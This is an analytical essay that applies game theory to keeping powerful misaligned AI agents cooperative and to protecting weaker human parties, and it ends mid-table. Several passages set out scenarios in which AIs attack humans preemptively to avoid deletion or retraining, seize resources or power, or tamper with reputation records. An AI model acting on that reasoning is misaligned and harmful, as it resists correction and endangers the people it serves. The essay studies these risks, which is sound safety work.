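# Enforcing cooperation among powerful AI agents with misaligned values

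## The problem and the terms it needs

Enforcing cooperation among misaligned AI agents is a problem in AI safety, and most of the tools for studying it come from game theory and political philosophy. An AI agent is a system that plans and acts in pursuit of a goal. A *misaligned agent* is one whose goals give little or no weight to human interests. The problem is to find what could make several powerful misaligned agents keep agreements with one another and leave weaker parties alone, when none would do either out of goodwill.

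Suppose three AI agents run most of an economy. One controls the power plants and data centres, another the factories, and the third freight and credit. They want different things, and none of them values people. People still own land, which the agents could cover with solar panels or mine for copper. The owners could not defend it by force against even one of the agents.

That makes the owners a *weaker party*, meaning anyone who cannot defend their holdings by force against the strongest agents. An AI model far less powerful than newer models would also be one. Taking the land without consent or payment would be *expropriation*. A *protection* is a rule or practice that keeps a weaker party's life, property or living conditions safe and requires the strong to give something up. An agent that stays out of a desert because it has no use for deserts gives up nothing, so its absence is not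 a protection.

Whether the three agents in this economy can cooperate is a separate question from whether their cooperation extends to the landowners. The agents could honour contracts, refrain from sabotage and settle disputes without war, yet still seize the land. Their cooperation may even put the landowners in more danger. An agent acting alone might hesitate to seize the land because its rivals could attack while its forces were busy, or fight it for the spoils. A treaty among the three removes both risks. They could ban all theft from one another, enforce the ban perfectly, and use the same treaty to divide the landowners' land among themselves.

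The usual definition of cooperation does not rule this out. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes problems of cooperation as those in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. It calls the problem relatively well defined for any given situation and set of agents, but human welfare counts only if humans are in that set. The paper also warns that agents can use skill at cooperation to shut others out, and that some of the abilities cooperation requires are close to those needed for coercion. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the If Anyone Builds It site, the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on superintelligence, argues that two AIs can agree on which of them owns what, and promise not to touch each other's things without a deal, while neither sees any need to declare that most of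 the Earth belongs to humans who could not put up much of a fight.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Even the agreement among the strong agents is hard to keep, as the prisoner's dilemma, the standard illustration, shows. Suppose two of them, A and B, promise not to sabotage each other's data centres. Each then chooses whether to keep the promise without seeing the other's choice. The numbers are payoffs, with A's listed first, and higher is better.

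| | B keeps the promise | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaks it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the promise, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 5 by breaking it. If B breaks it, A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by breaking it. So A does better by breaking the promise whatever B does, which makes breaking it A's *dominant* strategy. The same holds for B, so both break the promise and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had kept it. More intelligence would not help them avoid this outcome, at least as long as the game stays as shown in the table.

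An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual promise-keeping is not an equilibrium, because either agent can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by breaking its promise. Neither is the case where one agent exploits the other, because the victim can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by breaking its promise too. Mutual betrayal is the only equilibrium, because an agent that kept its promise while the other broke theirs would drop from 1 to 0.

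Another term does much of the work in what follows. A player's *guaranteed minimum* is the payoff it can secure even if all the others act against it. Game theorists call it the minmax payoff and write it

v = min (over the others' actions) of max (over the player's own actions) of the player's payoff.

In the table, the worst B can do to A is break the promise. A's best reply is to break it too, which yields 1, so A's guaranteed minimum is 1. No equilibrium can leave a player with less than its guaranteed minimum, since that player would gain by switching to its best reply.

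In game theory, each player's floor is the payoff that player can defend. This floor protects A and B, but it may be worth nothing to a landowner. Suppose her land yields her 3 a year, and she can neither resist a seizure nor make the agents regret it. If they act against her, she is left with whatever they cannot take, perhaps 0. There may well be an equilibrium in which she keeps her 3, but there may also be one in which she has 0, and the definition of equilibrium gives no reason to expect the first over the second.

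The table also leaves her out, since it has rows and columns only for A and B. If A and B had promised each other to share her land, the entry for mutual cooperation would still be 3, 3.

### Where punishment can come from

Suppose a punishment takes an amount *f* from anyone who breaks the promise. Breaking it then yields 5 − *f* instead of 5 against a partner who keeps it, and 1 − *f* instead of 1 against a partner who also breaks it. Once *f* is greater than 2, keeping the promise is better in both cases, and mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. This result doesn't depend on who imposes the penalty, but someone has to, and there are three candidates.

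The victim can punish the wrongdoer by striking back or by withholding something the wrongdoer wants. This can be quite effective among agents of similar strength, because each can cut off future dealings with the other. The penalty a landowner can impose is limited by what she can withhold or destroy.

Under *community enforcement*, the other agents punish a wrongdoer without any special authority, for example by refusing to trade with it or by joining forces against it. They can make the penalty very large, but the boycott or war also harms them, and they need some reason to treat the robbery of a human as an offence.

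Another option is a *central enforcer*, a single body with the power and the task to punish anyone who breaks the rules. The other agents then don't have to organise. The enforcer can punish even the strongest agent if it is stronger, but it could then also take the land for itself.

The penalty *f* can differ between victims. If an economy had a penalty of 10 for robbing an agent and 0 for robbing a person, trade among the agents would still run smoothly. So we need to check whether each proposed mechanism also raises the penalty for robbing a person.

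### Misaligned does not mean hostile

Enforcing cooperation among misaligned agents is worth studying because a misaligned agent need not be an enemy. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, call AI systems misaligned if they pursue goals humans do not desire, which does not mean they want to harm humans. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that wants only to have as many paperclips as possible. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, points out that such an agent could take a job, invest its wages and buy paperclips. It might well prefer to own the world and turn it into paperclips. But revolt is risky, so the agent would compare the number of paperclips it could expect from revolt with the number it could expect from taking part in the economy.

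So an indifferent agent responds to incentives. If the land is worth 4 to it and the penalty for seizing the land is 5, it leaves the land alone and feels no frustration. Assadi makes an exception for agents whose goal is cruelty itself, and thinks negotiating with them is probably impossible. Such an agent counts the harm as part of its gain, so stopping it takes a larger penalty, perhaps larger than anyone can impose.

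But an agent's indifference gives little protection by itself. If the penalty falls to 3, the same agent takes the land, though it is no more malicious than before. Mismatched goals alone can be enough to cause a war. *AI Rights for Human Safety* models humans and AIs under present law as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side's dominant strategy is to permanently disempower or destroy the other, even though the conflict would badly harm both.

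### One agent or many

All three kinds of punishment work only if someone can hurt the wrongdoer. If one agent is stronger than all the others combined, nobody can hurt it. It can take what it wants without a treaty or fear of retaliation, and it would lose little if every other agent thought worse of it. Assadi concedes that where only one agent matters, there is no coordination problem, and his case for respecting property no longer applies.

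A leader's strength has to be compared with that of its rivals combined. A leader that could beat any one rival can still lose to several at once, as Beren Millidge argued in a January 2026 blog post. His model was multiplayer strategy games, in which players gang up on anyone they see pulling far ahead. This restrains the leader only if its rivals actually join forces, which is itself a problem of cooperation.

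Many machines can make up a single agent. *If Anyone Builds It* counts any amount of cognitive machinery that does not seriously compete with itself as a single AI, so a million copies with one goal are one agent. It adds that separate AIs might fuse, or build a joint successor to represent their combined goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the general term in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A *singleton* is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could be a world government, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code so widely shared and well enforced that nobody could gain by leaving it.

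Whether the future holds one superintelligence or several is what the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the polarity problem. In their draft paper on it they begin with two AIs, a leader and a laggard, and three lengths of time: how long the leader needs to prepare an attack (AT), how long the laggard needs to prepare a defence (DT), and how far the laggard is behind (LT). The leader ends up alone if

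AT < LT + DT.

If the attack time is 100, the defence time is 50 and the lag is 51, the attack arrives at 100, just before the defence is ready at 101, and one agent remains. If scarce resources make both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack arrives at 150, after the defence is ready at 126, and two agents remain. The formula favours the attacker, because a laggard that builds defences as fast as the leader builds weapons is still late by the length of the lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the example of someone who is confident that the lag will be months while attack and defence take days. That person should put the chance of a single survivor at 92% or more, if the leader attacks as soon as it can.

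The leader might not attack. In a later version of the model, it weighs the value of victory (W) against that of a failed attack (L) and that of peace (N), and attacks if its chance of success is greater than (N − L)/(W − L). If victory is worth 10 and peace 6, the leader needs a better than one-in-five chance when a failed attack leaves it with 5, and a better than three-in-five chance when failure leaves it with 0. Making failure worse for the attacker therefore deters attacks, and a larger number of agents probably does this because more of them can join in the sanctions. A larger number also deters attacks because the attacker must divide its resources among more targets, must beat every one of them to rule alone, and may be attacked first if it does not know whether it is in the lead.

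Using these results here requires caution because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the agents cannot avoid conflict by bargaining. They defend the assumption with two conditions from the political scientist James Fearon. The first is that each side has private information and a motive to misrepresent it. The second, which is the enforcement problem, is that neither side can be trusted to keep a bargain that it would later profit from breaking. The agents strike when they would gain from it because nothing enforces a deal, though Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow that a leader with much to gain from trade might keep one.

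They tentatively conclude that many powerful AIs would be safer for people than a single winner. Suppose that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. A single winner would then have a 10% chance of sharing them, while about 10% of a large population would be advocates for humanity. Even without a majority, people might have some influence as junior members of a coalition, as small states sometimes do. They also see a danger of long, fruitless wars among the AIs, with humanity as a civilian casualty, and grant that a single winner could be the better bet if such wars were likely enough.

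The thought experiment offers the landowners less hope than it seems to, because the share of agents in their economy that care about people is zero, not 10%. With no advocates, the landowners can only hope to join a coalition, which depends on what they can offer it. The comparison still favours many agents over one, if only because a single misaligned agent would leave them no coalition to join. Millidge is less sure. He writes that a world of many AIs allows people to learn from early alignment failures, but that competition might erode whatever care for people the AIs began with. He leaves open which world is more dangerous.

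Nobody knows whether to expect a singleton or many agents. In 2005 Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would form eventually. If Anyone Builds It says this is hard to predict. Millidge leans towards many agents. In January 2026, Assadi put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 5 to 10%. In such an explosion, AI would repeatedly improve itself on a fixed stock of chips, which might carry one system past all the rest.

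### The debate so far

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a common power over them live in a state of war, in which each person has only what he can take and keep. He thought agreements could not end this war, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words" (chapter 17), so people must hand their strength to a sovereign, whose rules first make property possible. He assumed that people are roughly equal, since the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or in league with others, but that premise fails for landowners facing machines. The economist Robin Hanson (1994) considered software copies of human brains in *If Uploads Come First*, and suggested that they would seldom revolt if they were well integrated into society, partly because each group of rebels would fear being next. Bostrom's note on the singleton described something like Hobbes's sovereign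 on a planetary scale. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares used their companion site to reject the idea that AIs' need for law among themselves would keep humans safe. Assadi took the other side in a January 2026 essay, and again that February in episode 48 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk. In June the *Virginia Law Review* published Salib and Goldstein's case for giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue.

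## The weaker party's own bargaining power

In section 3 of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures living among people but far weaker in body and mind. They could not resist people or make people feel their resentment. Hume concluded that common humanity would require people to treat the creatures gently, but that people would owe them no justice. The creatures would keep their possessions only as long as people let them.

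Landowners facing misaligned agents would be worse off than these creatures, because the gentle treatment Hume describes depends on sympathy, and a misaligned agent has little or none for humans. They would have to rely on justice, which on Hume's account exists because it is useful to parties who are roughly equal. David Gauthier reached a similar conclusion in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He derived morality from the constraints that self-interested people would accept for mutual benefit, so anyone with nothing to offer the others falls outside it.

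A weaker party has something to bargain with if it can either hurt the stronger party, which Hume's creatures cannot do, or help it, which Gauthier's outsiders cannot do. The two most detailed arguments that people could restrain stronger AIs rely mainly on the ability to help, since they assume that people can make things the AIs want.

### Trade or steal

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) applies the economics of predatory rulers to a paperclip maximizer. The agent needs zinc that people own, and it can buy or steal it. After a theft, people can do nothing or spend resources to take the zinc back and punish the agent, for example with a fine or a cap on its electricity.

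The agent gets S from a theft that goes unpunished, E from trade, and −P from a theft that people punish, where

S > E > −P.

People do best when the agent trades. They lose H if they ignore a theft and C if they punish it. Thompson solves the game by backward induction, working out the last move first. After a theft, people will punish the agent only if C is smaller than H. In that case, the agent expects punishment, so it compares E with −P and trades. If C is larger, the agent expects to get away with theft, so it compares S with E and steals.

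Suppose that people lose 4 from a theft and 1 from punishing it. The agent trades instead of stealing, because people would punish a theft. If the agent grows stronger and people would lose 6 by punishing it, it steals. Threatening a harsher punishment would not help, because people would still lose more by carrying it out than by accepting the theft. They also tolerate any theft too small to be worth punishing, much as societies tolerate some crime.

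This version of the game assumes a government that can hurt the agent, but a weaker party lacks that ability. Thompson therefore removes the assumption and looks for other things that might restrain the agent.

### When people can leave

Suppose no government can punish the agent, but the agent has equally strong rivals, each dominating its own region. People can move some of their zinc production to a rival's region. The local agent can either take everything or *skim*, which means taking little enough that people prefer to stay. Thompson assumes that people leave for good after a single full theft.

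Let S now be the agent's gain from a full theft, T its yearly gain from skimming, and s what it can still take each year after people have left. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value the agent puts on a unit of zinc next year as a fraction of a unit this year. A patient agent has a δ close to 1. Skimming forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and stealing is worth S now plus δs/(1 − δ) later. The agent skims if

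δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The left side is the discounted loss of future zinc, and the right side is the extra zinc from stealing everything today.

Leaving helps only if a rival agent takes less. Thompson suggests that one might, because it has less use for zinc or is more benevolent, but accepts that people lose this option if the agents collude. Three agents that have already signed a treaty to divide up the landowners' land would have little trouble agreeing not to compete for the owners. When a miner leaves, the local agent loses what she would have produced, but a landowner can't take her land with her, so the agent gets it if she leaves. Competition among agents therefore protects income from work much better than it protects land.

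### The monopolist's best rate

If a single agent rules everywhere, people cannot escape it by moving. Thompson argues that even this agent would not take everything, drawing on the economist Mancur Olson's 1993 work on rulers with an *encompassing interest* in their subjects' output. Such a ruler can expect to collect a large share of whatever the country produces for years to come, so it loses by ruining the country.

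Suppose that people mine 100 tonnes of zinc a year if the agent takes nothing, and one tonne less for every percentage point of their output it takes. If the agent takes a fraction t of the zinc they mine, it collects 100t(1 − t) tonnes a year.

| Rate of taking | Tonnes mined | Tonnes for the agent | Tonnes people keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
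| 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent gets the most zinc at a rate of 50%. It could set a higher rate, and it has no objection to people being poor, but it would end up with less zinc. People keep 25 tonnes, a quarter of what they would have had if the agent had left them alone.

The agent could also announce a rate of 50%, wait until people have mined their 50 tonnes, and then take all of it. Suppose people mine only 10 tonnes a year after that, and the agent takes those too. Then S is 50, T is 25 and s is 10. The inequality above also applies here, so the agent keeps to the 50% rate if δ is at least 25/40, or 0.625.

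Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient, because it has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. But a long life does not make an agent patient if it can invest what it steals. An agent that can double its resources every year can turn a tonne seized today into two tonnes next year, so it values next year's tonne at half of this year's. Its δ is 0.5, and in this example it steals everything. An encompassing interest would therefore protect people least during periods of very fast growth, which many people expect after powerful AI arrives.

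Moreover, the agent's interest is in output. Thompson acknowledges that slavery fits the model. A patient slave-owner would provide food, healthcare and education to the extent that they raised production, and would avoid torture that lowered it. A retired miner produces nothing, so the agent would feed her only if the working miners would otherwise dig less.

### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last case, the agent has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many agents compete for the same zinc and none can count on holding it for long. The agent therefore no longer holds back to protect future output. Thompson adapted the model from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in late precolonial west central Africa.

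People move first in this game. If they mine a large surplus, the agent steals it. So they mine only what they need to live, which is too little to be worth stealing, and an agent that wants more zinc has to pay for it before they mine it. People then deliver what they promised, because otherwise the agent would recover its payment by taking what little they have. If the agent gets E from trade and I from ignoring people and spending its effort elsewhere, it pays in advance when its discount factor for the waiting time is at least I/E. Below that threshold, it ignores people and they stay poor. If trade is worth 10 and ignoring people is worth 6, the threshold is 0.6.

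This works without an organised strike. Any miner who digs a surplus without an advance loses it, so each has her own reason to stop.

In this case, people who face a patient agent receive the full value of a fair trade under the model's own payoffs, while the subjects of a patient monopolist pay tax forever. Thompson nevertheless presents the first case as the bleakest for people. The monopolist's subjects do worse because the model gives them no moves, not even the option of digging less until the agent pays. In the advance-payment game, the agent has no option of forcing people to dig, though an agent strong enough to take anything could presumably also threaten people who refuse to work. Refusing also depends on being able to live without trade, and once the agent has taken the farmland, miners can no longer feed themselves while they hold out for payment.

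### What the three conditions leave out

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people cannot credibly punish the agent, they cannot leave, and the agent is impatient. If any condition fails, the agent has a reason not to take everything.

This conclusion also depends on an assumption in the model's ordering of payoffs, that T is greater than s. This means the agent collects more each year by taxing people than it would get each year after robbing them. That is reasonable if only people can mine the zinc. But suppose that after driving them off, the agent can run its own machines in the same mines, which bring it 30 tonnes a year after costs. Now s is 30 and T is still 25. To prefer taxation, the agent would need a δ of at least 25/20, or 1.25, which is impossible because δ cannot be greater than 1.

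Patience can then make the agent more dangerous, because the long horizon that was supposed to make it a careful ruler gives it a reason to invest in replacing its subjects. Suppose that replacing people with machines leaves the agent 45 tonnes of zinc worse off in the first year, after counting everything it seizes, and brings in 5 extra tonnes in each later year. The agent would do this only if its δ were above 0.9, because only then would it value the later gains at more than 45 tonnes today.

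Thompson considers an agent that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. People could offer it something in return for stopping, and the greater the harm, the more they would be willing to offer. But this works only if they have something the agent wants, and if taking it from them would be at least as much trouble for the agent as reducing the pollution.

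### Many small trades instead of one war

Salib and Goldstein consider AIs roughly as capable as people, so either side could lose a war. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. The AIs' payoffs are listed first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore humans** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

Salib and Goldstein trace the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier to property law. A misaligned AI belongs to the company that made it. Every hour it spends on its own goals costs the company money, so the company has a reason to delete or retrain it, and the state will back the company if the AI resists. An AI that foresees this has a reason to attack first. A limited attack would invite retaliation, so each side does best to disempower the other permanently. Threatening to punish the AI would not deter it, since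 it already expects to be deleted.

Giving AIs a right not to be deleted would not reliably solve the problem. In the model, humans bound by such a law make the AIs work instead of trying to destroy them. If this gives the AIs 1500 and humans 3500, both sides accept it, because the AIs would get only 1000 by rebelling and humans would get only 3000 by leaving the AIs to pursue their own goals. But if the prize for a successful surprise attack is 3999 instead of 5000, no division works. The AIs need at least 1000 to obey, which leaves humans with at most 2999, less than the 3000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. The right also takes from humans whatever it gives to the AIs, so the AIs have reason to doubt that humans will keep honouring it.

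Trade can leave both sides better off. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Without a contract, whichever side performs second gains by cheating, so neither begins. If both can sue, neither gains by cheating. A single contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, because the side that broke it would leave no court in which to sue. But courts can enforce a series of smaller contracts, such as one for each vaccine. Salib and Goldstein would also give AIs property rights, so that they can keep what they earn, and the right to sue for damage. Without the right to sue for damage, humans could offer not to wreck an AI's servers as their side of a bargain.

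Each of these small trades brings each side 3, so after 1,667 of them each side has earned 5001, more than the 5000 it could have won by a surprise attack. This calculation leaves out discounting. With discounting, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ) today, where δ is now the discount factor from one trade to the next, and this is more than 5000 only if δ is greater than 0.9994. If δ is 0.999, the series is worth only 3000, less than an attack. Salib and Goldstein say discounting would in general only increase the number of trades required, but at this discount factor no number of trades is enough.

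How much each side must value future gains depends on how often they trade. With one trade a day, a side has to value next year's gains at about 80% of this year's, and with one trade a year, that rises to 99.94%. Salib and Goldstein chose these numbers only for illustration. They expect billions of contracts, so the requirement may be easy to meet while trade is frequent, but it becomes harder as people have less to sell.

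Even if both sides are patient enough, peace is only one of two equilibria. The other is mutual attack, because a side that expects an attack gets 1000 by attacking too and 0 by continuing to trade. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If peaceful trade is worth 5001, a side should choose it only when it is more than 99.9% sure that the other will do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, it needs to be only about 17% sure. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend giving AIs these rights early, while they are still weak and humans could exploit them without loss to themselves. Giving up that profit would be a costly signal that humans mean to keep the peace.

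The AIs may also use the proceeds of trade to become so strong that they no longer need to trade. Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional on duties, such as a ban on AIs improving their own abilities without human oversight. They accept that the rights make no difference for an AI that is already strong enough to defeat humanity while losing little.

### The power to destroy

War harms the winner too, which gives people some bargaining power even if they have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can then expect 40% of the total from war, so both prefer a settlement that gives them more than 40%, and avoiding war leaves a surplus of 20% to divide between them.

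If people's chance of winning falls to 5%, war is worth only 4% of the total to them and 76% to the AIs. The AIs still gain from a settlement, but they need to leave people only slightly more than 4% to prevent war. If the AIs are certain to win and war would destroy nothing, people have no bargaining power left, like the creatures Hume describes who cannot make their resentment felt.

People might be able to keep war unattractive to AIs by preparing to destroy something the AIs value. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand", a system that would cripple the world's production of advanced AI chips if the AIs took over. People can live without such chips, so losing them would hurt people much less than it would hurt an AI. The system would have to survive an AI's attempts to disable it beforehand, and an AI could weaken the threat by stockpiling chips. Even a system that worked perfectly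 would be useful only against a catastrophe, because no government would shut down the world's chip factories over one seized farm. Agents that took farms one at a time might therefore never trigger it.

### Why comparative advantage sets no floor

If people cannot do much damage, they need something to sell. The standard argument in economics is that they would have it even if AIs were better at every task, because they would still have a *comparative advantage* in some tasks. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others do by performing it. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Preparing the return herself would cost Alice $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty, even though Alice is faster.

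They apply the same reasoning to an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. It could maintain its own computers better than people can, but steering the repair robots would use computing power that could be finding primes. It might therefore pay people to do the repairs, perhaps with vaccine formulas. The better it is at finding primes, the more primes it gives up by doing anything else. On this view, people could even become very rich by serving AIs that outperform them at everything.

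Alice hires Betty to do her tax return because she can't do it and see clients at the same time. If she could copy herself for a few dollars, the copy would do the tax return instead. AIs can make such copies. Suppose an extra AI worker, including its chips, electricity and robot body, costs $1 an hour and does in one hour what a person does in two. Nobody would then pay a person more than 50 cents an hour for that work. Comparative advantage still holds, and there may well be some wage at which hiring a person leaves both sides better off than not trading, but that wage may not be enough to live on. If food and shelter cost the person the equivalent of $2 for every hour worked, 50 cents an hour won't cover them.

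Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that AIs can copy themselves, but point out that copies need hardware and power. If chips are scarce, an hour of chip time is valuable, so an extra AI worker costs far more than $1 and human wages can rise with its price. People don't need AI chips to live, so an AI could pay them in food and energy without giving up scarce chips. If energy is scarce instead, supporting human workers uses up what the AI lacks. Salib and Goldstein expect that the AI would then do the work itself, seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They hope that a very capable AI would build fusion reactors and so be short of chips rather than energy.

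That would have to remain true for as long as people depended on wages. The agents have a reason to build more chip factories whenever an hour of chip time is worth more than it costs to provide. They will go on building until some other input becomes scarce, probably one that people also use, such as energy, minerals or land. Chip scarcity could keep wages high for years, but the agents would be working to end it. Less capable AIs would be in a weaker position than people while the shortage lasted, because an outdated model runs on chips that could run its successors instead.

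Some tasks may stay with people for longer. Salib and Goldstein point to delicate manual work, and to the possibility that AIs trained on human writing will prefer to have people do certain jobs. They also note that when some goods become very cheap, work that machines cannot speed up can take a larger share of total spending. All three possibilities depend on AIs being unable or unwilling to replace people at some tasks.

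Comparative advantage also assumes that both sides keep what they own and decide only whether to trade, but a misaligned agent can take the weaker party's property instead. Suppose a landowner earns 3 a year from her farm, and an agent could earn 10 a year by covering the same land with solar panels. If her property were protected, the agent would have to offer her a rent between 3 and 10, and she would be better off than she is now. Without that protection, the agent would compare the rent with the cost of evicting her. The more valuable her land becomes, the more the agent can gain by robbing her.

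The agent can evict her, take the farm and still hire her to clean the panels, probably for less than before, because she can no longer live off her own crops.

Selling the land would protect its owner only briefly, because the agent could then take the money she received for it. Salib and Goldstein observe that trade in resources gives AIs a reason for peace only until the resources have changed hands. After that, peace depends on human labour being worth something. An owner who has nothing left to sell and cannot fight back is safe only if the agents respect property for their own reasons. Assadi claims they would, even if the owner produces nothing.

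## How powerful agents can cooperate without an enforcer

Keeping the peace among themselves can give agents a reason to leave people's property alone, but only if they are able to keep it. In the opening table, A and B sabotage each other's data centres, though both would get more if both kept their promise. Two changes to the game could help without adding an enforcer. The agents could meet again, so that a victim can retaliate, or they could read each other's code, so that each can refuse to cooperate with an agent that plans to cheat.

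### Retaliation in repeated dealings

Suppose A and B play the opening game repeatedly, with no known last round. Both follow a *grim trigger* strategy, which means they keep the promise until one of them breaks it, then break it in every later round.

An agent that keeps the promise gets 3 a round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) today, where δ is the discount factor from one round to the next. An agent that breaks it gets 5 once and 1 in every round after that. Keeping the promise is at least as good if

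3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

So A and B can cooperate if each values next round's payoffs at least half as much as this round's. The threat is believable because an agent that expects betrayal in every round can do no better than to betray in return.

The grim trigger fails if both agents know which round is the last. Nobody can retaliate after that round, so both agents break the promise when they reach it. They then have nothing to lose by breaking it in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

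It would also end cooperation for good if an agent mistook a power cut for sabotage. Under a milder rule, both agents break the promise for two rounds after a betrayal and then cooperate again. The punishment is smaller, so δ has to be at least 0.62. Punishing for only one round never works, because losing 2 next round cannot outweigh gaining 2 now.

The discount factor must also account for the chance that the relationship ends. If A values the next round at 90% of this one but sees only a 50% chance that it will still be dealing with B, its effective δ is 0.45, and it cheats.

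Retaliation also requires a victim that survives the first attack. Suppose sabotage has a probability q of disabling B permanently, after which A gets 5 in every later round. The patience condition becomes

δ ≥ 0.5/(1 − q).

If a first strike has a 25% chance of disabling B, the discount factor δ must be at least 0.67 for the threat of retaliation to deter it. If the chance is 50%, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. Retaliation can therefore deter an attack only while neither agent is likely to disable the other with a first strike.

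### The folk theorem

Game theorists call the general result the *folk theorem* because they knew it long before anyone published it. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of this research, gives a standard version. With some technical exceptions, if players are patient enough and see everything the others do, every feasible outcome that gives each player more than its guaranteed minimum can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. An outcome is feasible if the players can reach it by mixing the entries in the table.

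The agents can sustain mutual promise-keeping because it gives each of them 3 per round, more than the guaranteed minimum of 1. They can also sustain an arrangement in which B always keeps the promise and A breaks it every second round. A then averages 4 and B averages 1.5. B accepts this because the punishment for refusing would leave it with 1.

The theorem therefore shows that patient agents could cooperate, but not whether they will or on what terms. They also need some way to settle on the same equilibrium. Wolitzky notes that the economists Bowles and Gintis call this the "missing choreographer" problem.

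### Cooperation among strangers

The three agents in the opening economy would know one another and interact constantly. In an economy with many thousands of agents, a victim might never meet the cheat again, so other agents would have to punish the cheat. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that such community enforcement can work even if each agent knows only what has happened to it personally.

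Agents in this kind of community keep their promises until someone cheats them, and then cheat everyone they meet. Cheating therefore spreads from victim to victim until someone cheats the agent that started it, so a patient agent that foresees this keeps its promises.

The scheme looks fragile, and Wolitzky and the economist Takuo Sugaya later confirmed that it is. In their model, every agent has a small chance of being a type that always cheats. As the population grows, average payoffs fall almost to the level of mutual betrayal, however patient the normal agents are. This happens because a normal agent can cheat almost unpunished. If about 1% of 10,000 agents always cheat and a normal agent starts cheating too, the others experience what they would have with 101 cheats instead of 100, so their behaviour hardly changes. Any large population of AIs would probably contain a few that malfunction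 and always cheat.

Recognising each other isn't enough for agents to cooperate if each pair rarely meets. Wolitzky reports that cooperation becomes possible again if agents gossip, telling each partner what they know about everyone else.

Kandori's second result is that patient agents can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if every agent carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that the community updates systematically. An agent that cheats gets a bad label, so its later partners know to punish it. A partner that fails to do so gets a bad label too.

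AIs could undermine labels by changing their names. If newcomers started with a good label, an agent that took a new name after every betrayal would get 5 each round. Wolitzky describes a solution from Friedman and Resnick (2001), in which newcomers are treated worse at first. Suppose a newcomer has to keep its promise in its first round while its partner breaks its own, so the newcomer gets 0. Cheating and changing names then gains an established agent 2 this round but loses it 3 in the next, so the agent stays honest if δ is at least 2/3. The drawback is that honest newcomers get 0 in their first round too. Copying makes the problem worse, because one copy can cheat while another keeps a clean record, unless the community holds every copy responsible for the others.

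Agents may also tamper with their records. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2025) studies a very large population whose members meet at random and can delete entries from their own records. An agent with a good record can always keep it by deleting the latest entry, so its prospects never get worse, and it has a reason to cooperate only when cooperation would noticeably improve them. Because its prospects can improve only so far, it cooperates in a limited number of rounds. Pei proves that, in any equilibrium, sufficiently long-lived agents cooperate in only a negligible share of rounds. The same is true if agents can add entries and the records are noisy, so that honest behaviour sometimes produces a bad mark.

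Thompson's model of a predatory ruler suggests that a long life would make an AI careful, but in Pei's model, where agents can alter their records, a long life destroys cooperation. Records that agents cannot alter would avoid this problem, but someone has to keep them.

Even perfect records would protect people only if robbing a person earned a bad label.

### A weak third party

An example shows what repeated dealings can do for a weaker party. A and B play the opening game each round, and C, a landowner, produces 1 unit a round. A or B can take the unit, and she cannot stop them. If A and B fight, they destroy her output and neither gets it.

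Suppose A and B agree to treat robbing C as a breach of their own promise. An agent that robs her will lose B's cooperation anyway, so it may as well sabotage B in the same round. It then gets 5 + 1 = 6 once and 1 in every later round. To deter this, the agents need

δ ≥ (6 − 3)/(6 − 1) = 0.6.

The agents must be somewhat more patient than before, because there is more to steal. But if δ is 0.6 or higher, leaving C alone is part of an equilibrium. She keeps her unit even though she can't punish anyone and neither agent cares about her.

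Now suppose that A and B keep their promise to each other but take C's unit and split it. Each gets 3.5 a round. An agent that cheats on this arrangement still gets 6 once and 1 afterwards, so the condition is

δ ≥ (6 − 3.5)/(6 − 1) = 0.5.

| | A | B | C | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A and B protect C** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.6 |
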